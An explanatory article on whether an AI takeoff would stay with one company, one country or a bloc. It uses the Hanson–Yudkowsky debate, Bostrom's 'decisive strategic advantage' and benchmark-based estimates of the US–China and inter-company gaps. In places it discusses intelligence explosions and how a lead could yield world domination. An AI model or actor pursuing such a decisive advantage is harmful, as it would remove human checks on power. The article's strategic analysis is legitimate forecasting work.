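# AI takeoff within one country or bloc rather than one company

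## What it means for an AI takeoff to be local to a company, a country or a bloc

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers have considered takeoffs lasting from a few hours to several decades. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff that happens because AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, which then speed it up further. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965.

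The locality of an AI takeoff is the degree to which its gains stay with one actor. An advance may stay with the organisation that makes it, or it may spread through publications, products, staff who change jobs, and theft. Economists call this spread diffusion. A takeoff is local to a company when that company is far ahead of all others, including those in its own country. It is local to a country when that country's companies are close to each other and far ahead of all foreign companies. It can also be local to a bloc, a group of countries that share access to chips, models or research and restrict access for everyone else. The lead is measured as the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability.

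Whether a takeoff is local to a company, a country or a bloc determines who controls what happens next. If one company is a year ahead of the world, a few executives have that control. If five companies in one country are equally advanced and a year ahead of everyone else, no executive has it, but the government with legal authority over all five might.

### One project or the whole economy

The argument about locality goes back to blog posts that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which develops a set of tools that improve one another, keeps the main improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such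 a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers for this kind of loop. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool rarely becomes effective through a few key insights alone. It also needs thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a team that isolates itself loses access to most of them.

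Hanson also listed factors that affect the winner's margin in a technology race. The margin grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when past wins help a competitor win again. It shrinks when information leaks, or when competitors share standards or need inputs from each other, though legal barriers can prevent such sharing. Yudkowsky accepted these factors but complained that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title. He added several factors, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its next input.

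Hanson's examples were firms making lawnmowers and mobile phones, but the factors apply equally well to countries. Engineers move between companies in the same city, and those companies often buy from the same suppliers. Licensing rules and security clearance requirements can keep a foreign competitor from hiring those engineers or buying from those suppliers. The factors can therefore have different values within a country than across its border, and predict a narrow margin between domestic companies but a wide one between them and foreign competitors.

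Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump, taking weeks or hours, which he and Hanson called "foom". He wrote that most critics disputed the speed, whereas Hanson disputed the locality. Yudkowsky argued that the jump would be local because AI programs would have incompatible designs. Even if two programs ran the same source code, each would store its concept of an apple in a form the other could not read. Likewise, a code improvement written for one program would work in few others. Each project would therefore have to do its own learning, and the compound returns would stay within the project that produced them.

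Yudkowsky also summarised Hanson's view, though he warned that he might be attacking a straw man. In his summary, a diverse population of specialised AIs trades knowledge and skills, and the whole economy accelerates together. Hanson himself thought minds were like cities, which work well mostly by getting lots of details right. He argued that this is why nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly worth more than all the others.

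Events have favored Hanson's view of the mechanism. AI developers converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so a better training method from one laboratory usually works in the next. Developers still cannot simply transfer what one model has learned to another that was trained separately, but they can train one on the other's outputs, which is called distillation. Incompatibility now gives little reason to expect a lead to stay with one developer, though secrecy, scarce chips and the speed of progress might still keep it there.

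### Why the leading nation is not far ahead

Both men had mostly been comparing one project with the world economy. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) brought countries into the argument by asking himself why the leading nation is not vastly ahead of the runner-up. If knowledge makes further knowledge easier to produce, the country with the most knowledge should pull further ahead every year.

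He answered that knowledge spreads across borders. China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, and he thought China was catching up because it could easily import what others had already worked out. He contrasted this with the ancestors of humans, who moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool.

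Yudkowsky then sketched two extremes. In the local one, there are few leading projects, they do not publish, and a seven-day lead grows large enough for the leader to shut down its rivals. In the global one, many projects have similar designs, inventors earn more by selling an innovation than by hoarding it, and laggards catch up. He noted that these features might not occur together. A national takeoff is one possible mixture, in which the global conditions hold among one country's companies and the local conditions hold between that country and the rest of the world. Even his global extreme left out biological humans, who could not install the new algorithms in their own brains. He compared them to poor countries whose laws keep foreign capital out.

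He argued that if the returns to self-improvement are large enough, the winner takes everything no matter how freely people share, which counts against a national takeoff. His example, which he thought too extreme to be plausible, was a simple trick that yields superintelligence five seconds after its discovery. No runner-up, whether in the next building or on another continent, would find the same trick within those five seconds. A takeoff can be national only if it is slow enough for domestic rivals to keep learning from each other while it happens.

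Knowledge may also stop crossing borders during a takeoff. A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems do the research, because no humans would know the important secrets. That seems right about recruiting insiders, but it is less convincing about methods that don't need them. A foreign buyer can still take a product apart, and a hacker can still copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

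Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came closest to describing the national case in a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading-group guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or perhaps stay within one country or coalition during a war. He reasoned that a technology is worth more when its owner can deploy it more widely, so a small group normally sells or leases what it has. In a war, however, a sale may strengthen an enemy. Even then, he expected sharing to widen within alliances until a handful of factions remained. If he is right, a takeoff that stayed inside a border would do so because of hostility between states, which would do little to stop the technology from spreading among companies at home.

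### When a lead becomes decisive

A chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", in the wording that Grace gives. An actor can have such an advantage without using it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and may have been able to dominate militarily, but it did not impose a world government.

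How long a lead a project needs depends on the speed of the takeoff. Suppose two projects follow the same path with nothing leaking between them. If the leader's capability at time *t* is *A*(*t*) and the follower started *L* months later, the follower's capability is *A*(*t* − *L*). The lead stays at *L* months, but the gap in capability widens as progress accelerates. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts one year. The AI takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover, the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A leader six months ahead reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15.

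A second company in the leader's country, one month behind, would pass the crossover in month 10 and finish in month 13. When the leader finishes, the second company would be two-thirds of the way through the steep part, and the foreign project would not have begun it. The country would clearly have an advantage over the foreign project, but whether the leading company also has one over the second company depends on what it can do in a month.

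Bostrom looked for typical gaps in past technology races and very roughly estimated the lag between the United States and the Soviet Union at 49 months for the fission bomb, 60 months for missiles with several independently targeted warheads, and one month for human spaceflight. Because these races were between countries, they are some evidence about national leads but very little about leads between companies.

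He was less sure how large the winning project would be. Success might take a very large research programme, or a small group might add the last idea to decades of published work, and he did not rule out a lone hacker. A small team is more likely to win if the system depends on getting a few principles right than if it has many parts to tune. Frontier training now needs data centres that only large companies and states can afford, which makes a lone hacker very unlikely to succeed.

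AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* sets out the standard objection to company-level dominance before answering it. The objection is that growth will be continuous and spread over many projects, trade and theft will distribute it further, and coalitions will form against any frontrunner. This argument has force against a single company winning, but it does not settle whether a single country could, since the many projects could all be in one country.

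### The two gaps

How local a lead is depends on two gaps. The domestic gap is the leading company's lead over its nearest rival at home. The foreign gap is the country's lead over its nearest foreign rival, comparing the best system on each side. The months below are invented for illustration.

| Domestic gap | Foreign gap | Where the lead lies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (10 months) | Large (12 months) | One company | One laboratory has automated its research and nobody else, at home or abroad, is close |
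| Small (1 month) | Large (12 months) | One country | Three companies in one country match each other within weeks; the best foreign system is a year behind |
| Large (12 months) | Small (1 month) | Two national champions | Two countries have one strong company each, running level |
| Small (1 month) | Small (1 month) | Nowhere in particular | Companies in several countries reach each new capability within weeks of each other |

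Older technologies fall into the same categories. The atomic bomb came from a single American project that had no domestic competitor and a four-year lead over the Soviet one. With silk, the lead belonged to a whole country. Producers across China knew the craft, the penalty for revealing it or exporting silkworms was death, and by Bostrom's account the monopoly lasted more than two thousand years. Each superpower had one human spaceflight programme, and their first crewed flights were a month apart. The Diffie–Hellman method for exchanging encryption keys became available to readers everywhere when it was published in 1976. British government cryptographers had already known it for some years, so a lead can exist without outsiders seeing it.

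Subtracting the domestic gap from the foreign gap gives the lead the country would keep without its best company. That lead is two months in the first row and eleven months in the second. The two rows call for quite different policies, but "Country X is a year ahead" is true of both, so the common error of quoting only the foreign gap hides the difference.

A bloc's lead is the gap between the best company in any member country and the best company outside the bloc. The single-country figure is also useful, because if one member is a year ahead of its own allies, the bloc has a lead only for as long as that member shares its AI.

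### Hosting a lead and commanding it

None of these measurements shows who is in charge. Bostrom distinguished the people who build a system from those who control whether and how it is built. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. Scientists and engineers designed the bomb, the army controlled the scientists, and the army answered to a government whose electorate was about a tenth of the world's adults. A state can host the leading AI company without having this kind of control over it. The company may make its own decisions, and it may run its models in a data centre abroad, where another government can cut the power. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project they thought was close to a takeoff, if they noticed it.

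A country is not automatically one strategic actor, which writers can overlook when they apply the term "decisive strategic advantage" to countries. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, for example, uses "DSA-AI" for a system through which the United States might acquire such an advantage, and likens this to the "decisive economic and military advantage" in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Grace points out that copies of an AI program could together outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if different parties control them. Five competing laboratories in one country are in much the same position until someone can direct them together.

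Someone judging the level of a lead therefore has to find out the following, in this order:

1. Which company has the most capable system, counting systems it has not released.
2. How many months behind its nearest domestic rival is.
3. How many months behind the nearest foreign company is, and the nearest one outside the bloc.
4. How fast the frontier is moving, since six months may be trivial in a takeoff that lasts twenty years and decisive in one that lasts a year.
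5. Which channels carry knowledge between companies at home and which carry it abroad, because these decide whether today's gaps will last.
6. Who can direct or stop the leading system: its developer, the host government, an ally with the servers on its soil, or nobody.

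## Measuring the lead between companies and between countries

To measure a lead in months, compare the dates on which different companies reached the same level of capability. The procedure is:

1. Choose a measure that one tester has applied to every company in the same way, and on which the best systems are still well short of a perfect score.
2. Note each company's best score so far and the date it first reached that score. A country's score is that of its best company.
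3. Find the date on which the leader first reached the follower's best score. The gap is the number of months between the two dates.
4. Do this for the leader's nearest domestic rival, and again for its nearest foreign rival.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026. V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put it eight months behind the frontier.

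This method measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The figure that matters in a takeoff is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which nobody knows until the follower gets there. The two figures are the same only if the follower now improves as fast as the leader did. If a shortage of chips slows DeepSeek down, it will need more than eight months to reach the level American companies had in April.

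News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best Chinese models 2.7% behind the best American ones. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3%, which it also called the lowest on record. A gap of 6% in June can't be a record low if the gap was 2.7% in April, so these figures must come from different tests or ways of averaging.

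A percentage gap in scores also doesn't convert into time. Suppose the leader took eight months to climb from 90.5 to 93 on a test marked out of 100. A follower that scores 90.5 today is 2.7% behind in score and eight months behind in time.

### The gap between American companies

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol.

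Converting OpenAI's two-point lead into months requires a rate of progress. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. At that rate, two points is one month. But OpenAI took eight months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and at that rate two points is two months. A fair estimate of the domestic gap is therefore one to two months.

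Who leads also depends on the subject. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. Software engineering is probably more relevant to an intelligence explosion, since so much AI research consists of writing and running code.

The pattern was much the same in November, after both companies had released new models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that these two models lead Epoch's index, ahead of Google's. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and recursive self-improvement. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. They thought Google's Gemini 4 Neon was an impressive improvement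 but still overrated.

A two-point difference may also be partly noise. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives Epoch's index better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets users compare two models directly. That comparison is needed before calling a gap this small a lead.

### The gap between the United States and China

Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. Through the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

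CAISI uses its own benchmarks to compare the most capable publicly released American and Chinese models over time. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the best Chinese model when CAISI tested it, but it was still behind the leading American models and only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. The eight-month gap comes from the April 2026 test of V4 Pro, and CAISI's results suggested that the gap was widening.

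The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. DeepSeek, which also has a stake in the answer, estimated that it was three to six months behind. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis reports that DeepSeek considers V4 comparable to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The dispute is therefore about which American model V4 matches. The gap is eight months if V4 matches GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about four if it matches GPT-5.2, released that December.

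Epoch's figures for open-weight models support the lower number. They measure the gap with China only indirectly, because they exclude closed Chinese models and include open American ones. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the best Chinese model of any kind can't have been further behind than those were. On Epoch's index, China was therefore at most about four months behind on average between January and May 2026, half of CAISI's figure for April. The two organisations use different benchmarks, and the choice of benchmarks can evidently double the estimated gap.

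Open-weight models also limit how far behind other countries can be. A company in a third country can download the best one and run it, if it has the chips. Any country able to run such a model was therefore roughly four months behind the American frontier, even if it had no developers of its own.

In July the gap looked smaller still. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 after one day of benchmarking. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. It ranked third, behind those two models, on an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis. On that index, Moonshot had passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within about three months of its announcement in April.

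By late November, expectations had shifted toward a wider gap. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. This is a forecast, so it shouldn't be averaged with the measured gap for 2026, which is between four and eight months, with a few results below that.

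Part of this spread comes from differences in how the tests are run. A model scores higher when the tester gives it better tools or a larger computation budget. A developer publishing its own results can also choose the benchmarks and settings that suit its model. The scores being compared should therefore come from the same tester. For example, subtracting Moonshot's score for K3 from CAISI's score for an American model would not give a meaningful measure of the gap.

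### Turning months into capability

The best-known measure of how fast frontier AI is advancing comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and is described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a human needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes them much faster.

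*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a leader *g* months ahead has a horizon 2^(*g*/*d*) times as long as the follower's. For example, if *d* is 3.6, an invented domestic gap of two months is 0.56 doublings, or a factor of about 1.5. An invented foreign gap of eight months is 2.2 doublings, or a factor of about 4.7. The next table gives the same calculation for the measured gaps.

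| Comparison | Gap in months | Ratio of time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra over Fable 5.1 (scores from Lee) | 1–2 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Closed over open-weight models, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 | 2.2 |
| US over DeepSeek V4, April 2026 (DeepSeek's own estimate) | 3–6 | 1.8–3.2 |
| US over China, average for 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 | 3.8 |
| US over DeepSeek V4, April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 | 4.7 |
| US over China, upper end of the November 2026 forecast (Ahmed) | 9 | 5.7 |

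If the leader has a time horizon of 27 hours, a domestic rival one or two months behind has a horizon of about 18 to 22 hours, and a foreign rival four to eight months behind has a horizon of about 6 to 12 hours. These values are implied, because METR has not published a full set of horizons for the newest American and Chinese models.

The table uses the current doubling rate for every row, which overstates the older capability gaps. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a seven-month gap was a factor of about 2, whereas it is now a factor of nearly 4. China could therefore have stayed the same number of months behind while the capability gap between the two countries' systems grew much larger. That may be part of why people disagree about whether the gap is widening.

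The doubling time is the most certain of these numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift all the companies' horizons together, so it affects the ratio between two horizons less than it affects either one alone.

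The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. In a March note, METR (2026) called it the most important source of uncertainty, since only about 230 tasks covered the range from one second to more than 20 hours. Long tasks were especially scarce, so the best models had nearly solved the whole set. Cotra reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference equal to about 13 months of progress at the rate METR reported in November and larger than any gap in the table. Tests like this can't distinguish two leading companies, and a small difference between their scores is not evidence that they are level.

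The same ratio also doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time, so the conversion is more reasonable at today's horizons than it was for older models.

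All these horizons refer to well-specified tasks, and ordinary work is messier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with those OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A factor of 4.7 therefore means that one country's AI can do tasks 4.7 times as long on a test like METR's, not that it does 4.7 times as much useful research.

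### The Mythos lead of spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it later released to the public with extra safeguards as Fable 5. Some observers thought Anthropic had taken a clear and surprisingly large lead over its American rivals. If they were right, the lead belonged for a time to one company rather than to the American industry as a whole.

Anthropic had hardly any lead over OpenAI on one important measure, cybersecurity. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in the same month, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested both GPT-5.5 and Mythos on expert-level cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71% and Mythos on 69%, a difference within the margin of error. Since Anthropic's strongest warnings about Mythos concerned cybersecurity, this is strong evidence against a large lead in that field.

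The lead in general capability lasted longer. In mid-July Fable 5 was still first on the Artificial Analysis index, with GPT-5.6 Sol second. By autumn GPT-6 Astra had passed the updated Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. So Anthropic's general lead over OpenAI lasted between three and about six months. It was probably small by the end of that period, since GPT-5.6 Sol was only two points behind Fable 5.1. A US government order took Fable 5 offline for part of June, which affected access to the model but not its capability.

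METR's time horizons can't show how large the lead was at its peak. When METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart had no figure for GPT-5.5.

Whether the Mythos episode counts as a company-level lead depends on the speed of the takeoff. At the current doubling rate, a three-month lead is a factor of 1.8 and a six-month lead is a factor of 3.2. Neither seems enough to call Anthropic far ahead of everyone else, and OpenAI caught up without difficulty. But in Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff, going from the crossover to strong superintelligence takes only three months, so a lead of the same length at that point could be decisive. The episode is best described as a brief company-level lead in general capability, at a time when such a lead was not yet decisive.

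Kimi K3 ranked directly after GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so on that index the second American company was not far ahead of the first Chinese one. Someone who measured the lead only in that month might have concluded that it belonged to Anthropic rather than to the United States as a whole. But the ranking doesn't show how many months separated the two models, and K3's results were a day old.

### A national lead with several companies in it

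Over 2026 as a whole, most of the lead belonged to the United States rather than to one company. Once OpenAI had caught up, the leading American company was one to two months ahead of its closest domestic rival and four to eight months ahead of its closest foreign one. Without its best company, the United States would still have been two to seven months ahead, though a two-month lead is small enough that one good Chinese release could remove it.

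China's companies are also close together. According to the CFR analysis, DeepSeek V4 was narrowly the strongest Chinese model of the spring, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 performed comparably on most public benchmarks. By June Zhipu's next model topped a global ranking for agentic coding, and in July Moonshot released K3. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies building competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, and describes the American frontier as a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If one company in either country failed, the gap between the two countries would therefore change very little.

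None of these studies shows a frontier developer in any other country, so for now the lead of an American-led bloc is the same as that of the United States alone.

### Models that the public tests miss

All the gaps so far come from models that companies have released or announced. Companies use their models internally first, sometimes for months, and this can hide a lead. If the leader keeps a model in-house for *h* months before release and the follower does so for *k* months, the real gap is the public gap plus *h* minus *k*. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be one month apart, but the leader waited four months before release and the follower waited one. The real gap is then four months, about as large as the lower estimates of the gap with China. Likewise, if Chinese companies hold their models for less time before release than American ones do, the public figures understate the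 American lead.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the one close look outsiders have had inside a leading company. It drew on confidential evidence, including results for unreleased models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If rivals are not speeding up equally, Anthropic's position relative to them will improve, even if the public scores don't show it yet.

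The assessment included a graph of Anthropic's public and unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public models and took them to be other versions of those models. They differed from the public models by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the graph's trend of 29 points a year. This gap is too small to turn a national lead into a company's lead.

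But this is only a partial view of one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. Applying the correction properly would also require knowing when OpenAI, Google and the leading Chinese companies each first ran their best models internally, and public benchmarks don't record those dates.

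## Finding what carries knowledge between companies and across borders

The leading American company is much further ahead of its Chinese rivals than of its domestic ones. Access to chips probably explains part of that difference. The rest depends on how companies learn what others have worked out, and national borders block only some of the ways they do this.

### Staff who change employer

A researcher who moves to a rival brings knowledge that no paper contains, such as which experiments failed. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the past year, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

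Some of the people making these moves are very senior. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, announced that he was leaving DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic. The moves can also be quick. Lilian Weng announced in July that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded. Within days, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), she was reported to be returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

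Far fewer researchers move from the United States to China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The sample came from authors at one academic conference, so it may not represent the staff of frontier companies. It also excludes researchers who never left China, whose share Sheehan and Zhuang think is growing.

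Ten people can still matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. But Yang brought home research training, which transfers knowledge more slowly than hiring an engineer who worked on a rival's model last month.

China also restricts movement in the other direction. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites a Bloomberg report that senior researchers at private AI companies have had to surrender their passports. This helps China keep its own experts and secrets, but does little to protect an American lead, which depends on what reaches China.

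Staff move freely between allied countries. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and as its share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI gained the most. Staff moves may therefore keep the countries in a bloc close together in AI development, as well as the companies within one country.

### California's ban on non-compete agreements

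A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California's ban on these agreements dates from an 1872 statute, and a broader version took effect in January 2024, according to WSGR's *California Extends Prohibition on Noncompete Agreements* (2024). The law now voids them in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions (as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so their staff there can usually join a rival as soon as they resign.

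California's ban on non-competes applies only within the state. Most other American states enforce a non-compete if its terms are reasonable, and Fortune (2025) listed strict non-competes among the ways AI companies keep researchers. If the leading laboratories were in a state that enforced them, knowledge would probably spread between them more slowly. A country with several AI companies will therefore not necessarily have a domestic gap as small as California's.

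Californian companies can still sue over trade secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job applicants. Procopio's *California’s Ban on Non-Competes Is Reshaping Competition Through Trade Secret Litigation* treats the case as part of a wider trend. Lawsuits are much less useful against someone who remembers that an approach didn't work than against someone who takes documents.

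None of this evidence measures how quickly researchers who change employers bring techniques with them. The small gap between American companies is consistent with fast transfer through staff, but it would also appear if companies with similar resources made the same discoveries independently.

### Suppliers, cloud providers and investors

American AI companies invest in one another, buy one another's services and rent computing from the same cloud providers, according to Axios. A supplier that solves a problem for one customer can sell the solution to the next, and an investor with shares in two AI companies hears about both companies' plans. Technical knowledge could plausibly spread through these ties, but there is no good evidence of how much does or how fast. The main effect of the ties may be to give the companies similar equipment, so that a method developed at one works at another.

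The American and Chinese governments are both restricting these links across their borders. American export controls limit the supply of chips to China. In April 2026 Chinese agencies told leading AI companies, including Moonshot and ByteDance, to refuse American capital unless they had clearance.

Deals between companies can be harder to complete across borders than within one country. Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of the team at his start-up, Character.ai. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, for a similar sum, Beijing blocked the deal. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had already summoned two of the founders from Singapore and told them they could not leave China.

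### Published research

A published paper reaches Beijing as soon as it reaches San Francisco, so the only way to slow the spread of knowledge through papers is to publish less or later. Since at least April 2025, DeepMind has had a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

Six months is about the length of the American lead over China, so a delay like this could matter. A domestic rival can hire one of the paper's authors during the embargo, while a foreign rival usually has to wait or work out the method for itself. Secrecy about papers therefore tends to widen the gap between countries more than the gap between domestic companies, as long as staff keep moving between those companies.

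Tighter publication rules may even make scientists change jobs more often. Zeki's researchers told Nolan that the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. If so, DeepMind slowed the spread of knowledge through papers, which everyone can read, but increased its spread through scientists who leave for American competitors.

### What a product reveals, and the case of o1

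A new product shows every competitor that something can be done. That alone saves them work, because they no longer have to wonder whether the approach is possible. Its announcement, price, speed and outputs give further clues. Competitors in any country can learn this way, but only once a company announces or releases what it has.

OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. It said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for the successful ones. It published graphs in which accuracy rose with the computation used for training and for answering. It did not publish the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

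DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after the announcement, it released R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and coding. Among OpenAI's American rivals, Google had released an experimental reasoning model in December, and Anthropic released its first in February, so the border made no visible difference to how quickly this idea spread.

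Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they did it. They started with DeepSeek's existing base model, V3, and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. Training then made it more likely to produce the answers that scored above their group's average, using the quantity

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

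where *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The right answers then get an *A* of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. In this first stage the researchers gave the model no examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it began to check and revise its own work.

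A company starting from nothing would have needed longer than DeepSeek's four months to copy o1. DeepSeek's researchers had published this training algorithm early in 2024, months before o1 appeared, as a simpler version of one that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. DeepSeek also had a strong team, and it finished a suitable base model in December. o1 mainly added evidence that reinforcement learning on a large scale would work well.

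Text written by OpenAI's models also crossed the border. Guo and colleagues found that some web pages in the training data for DeepSeek's V3 contained many answers written by those models, and V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They wrote that they had not intentionally added any such answers in the final phase of V3's initial training. Deliberate distillation and the theft of model weights can transfer far more knowledge.

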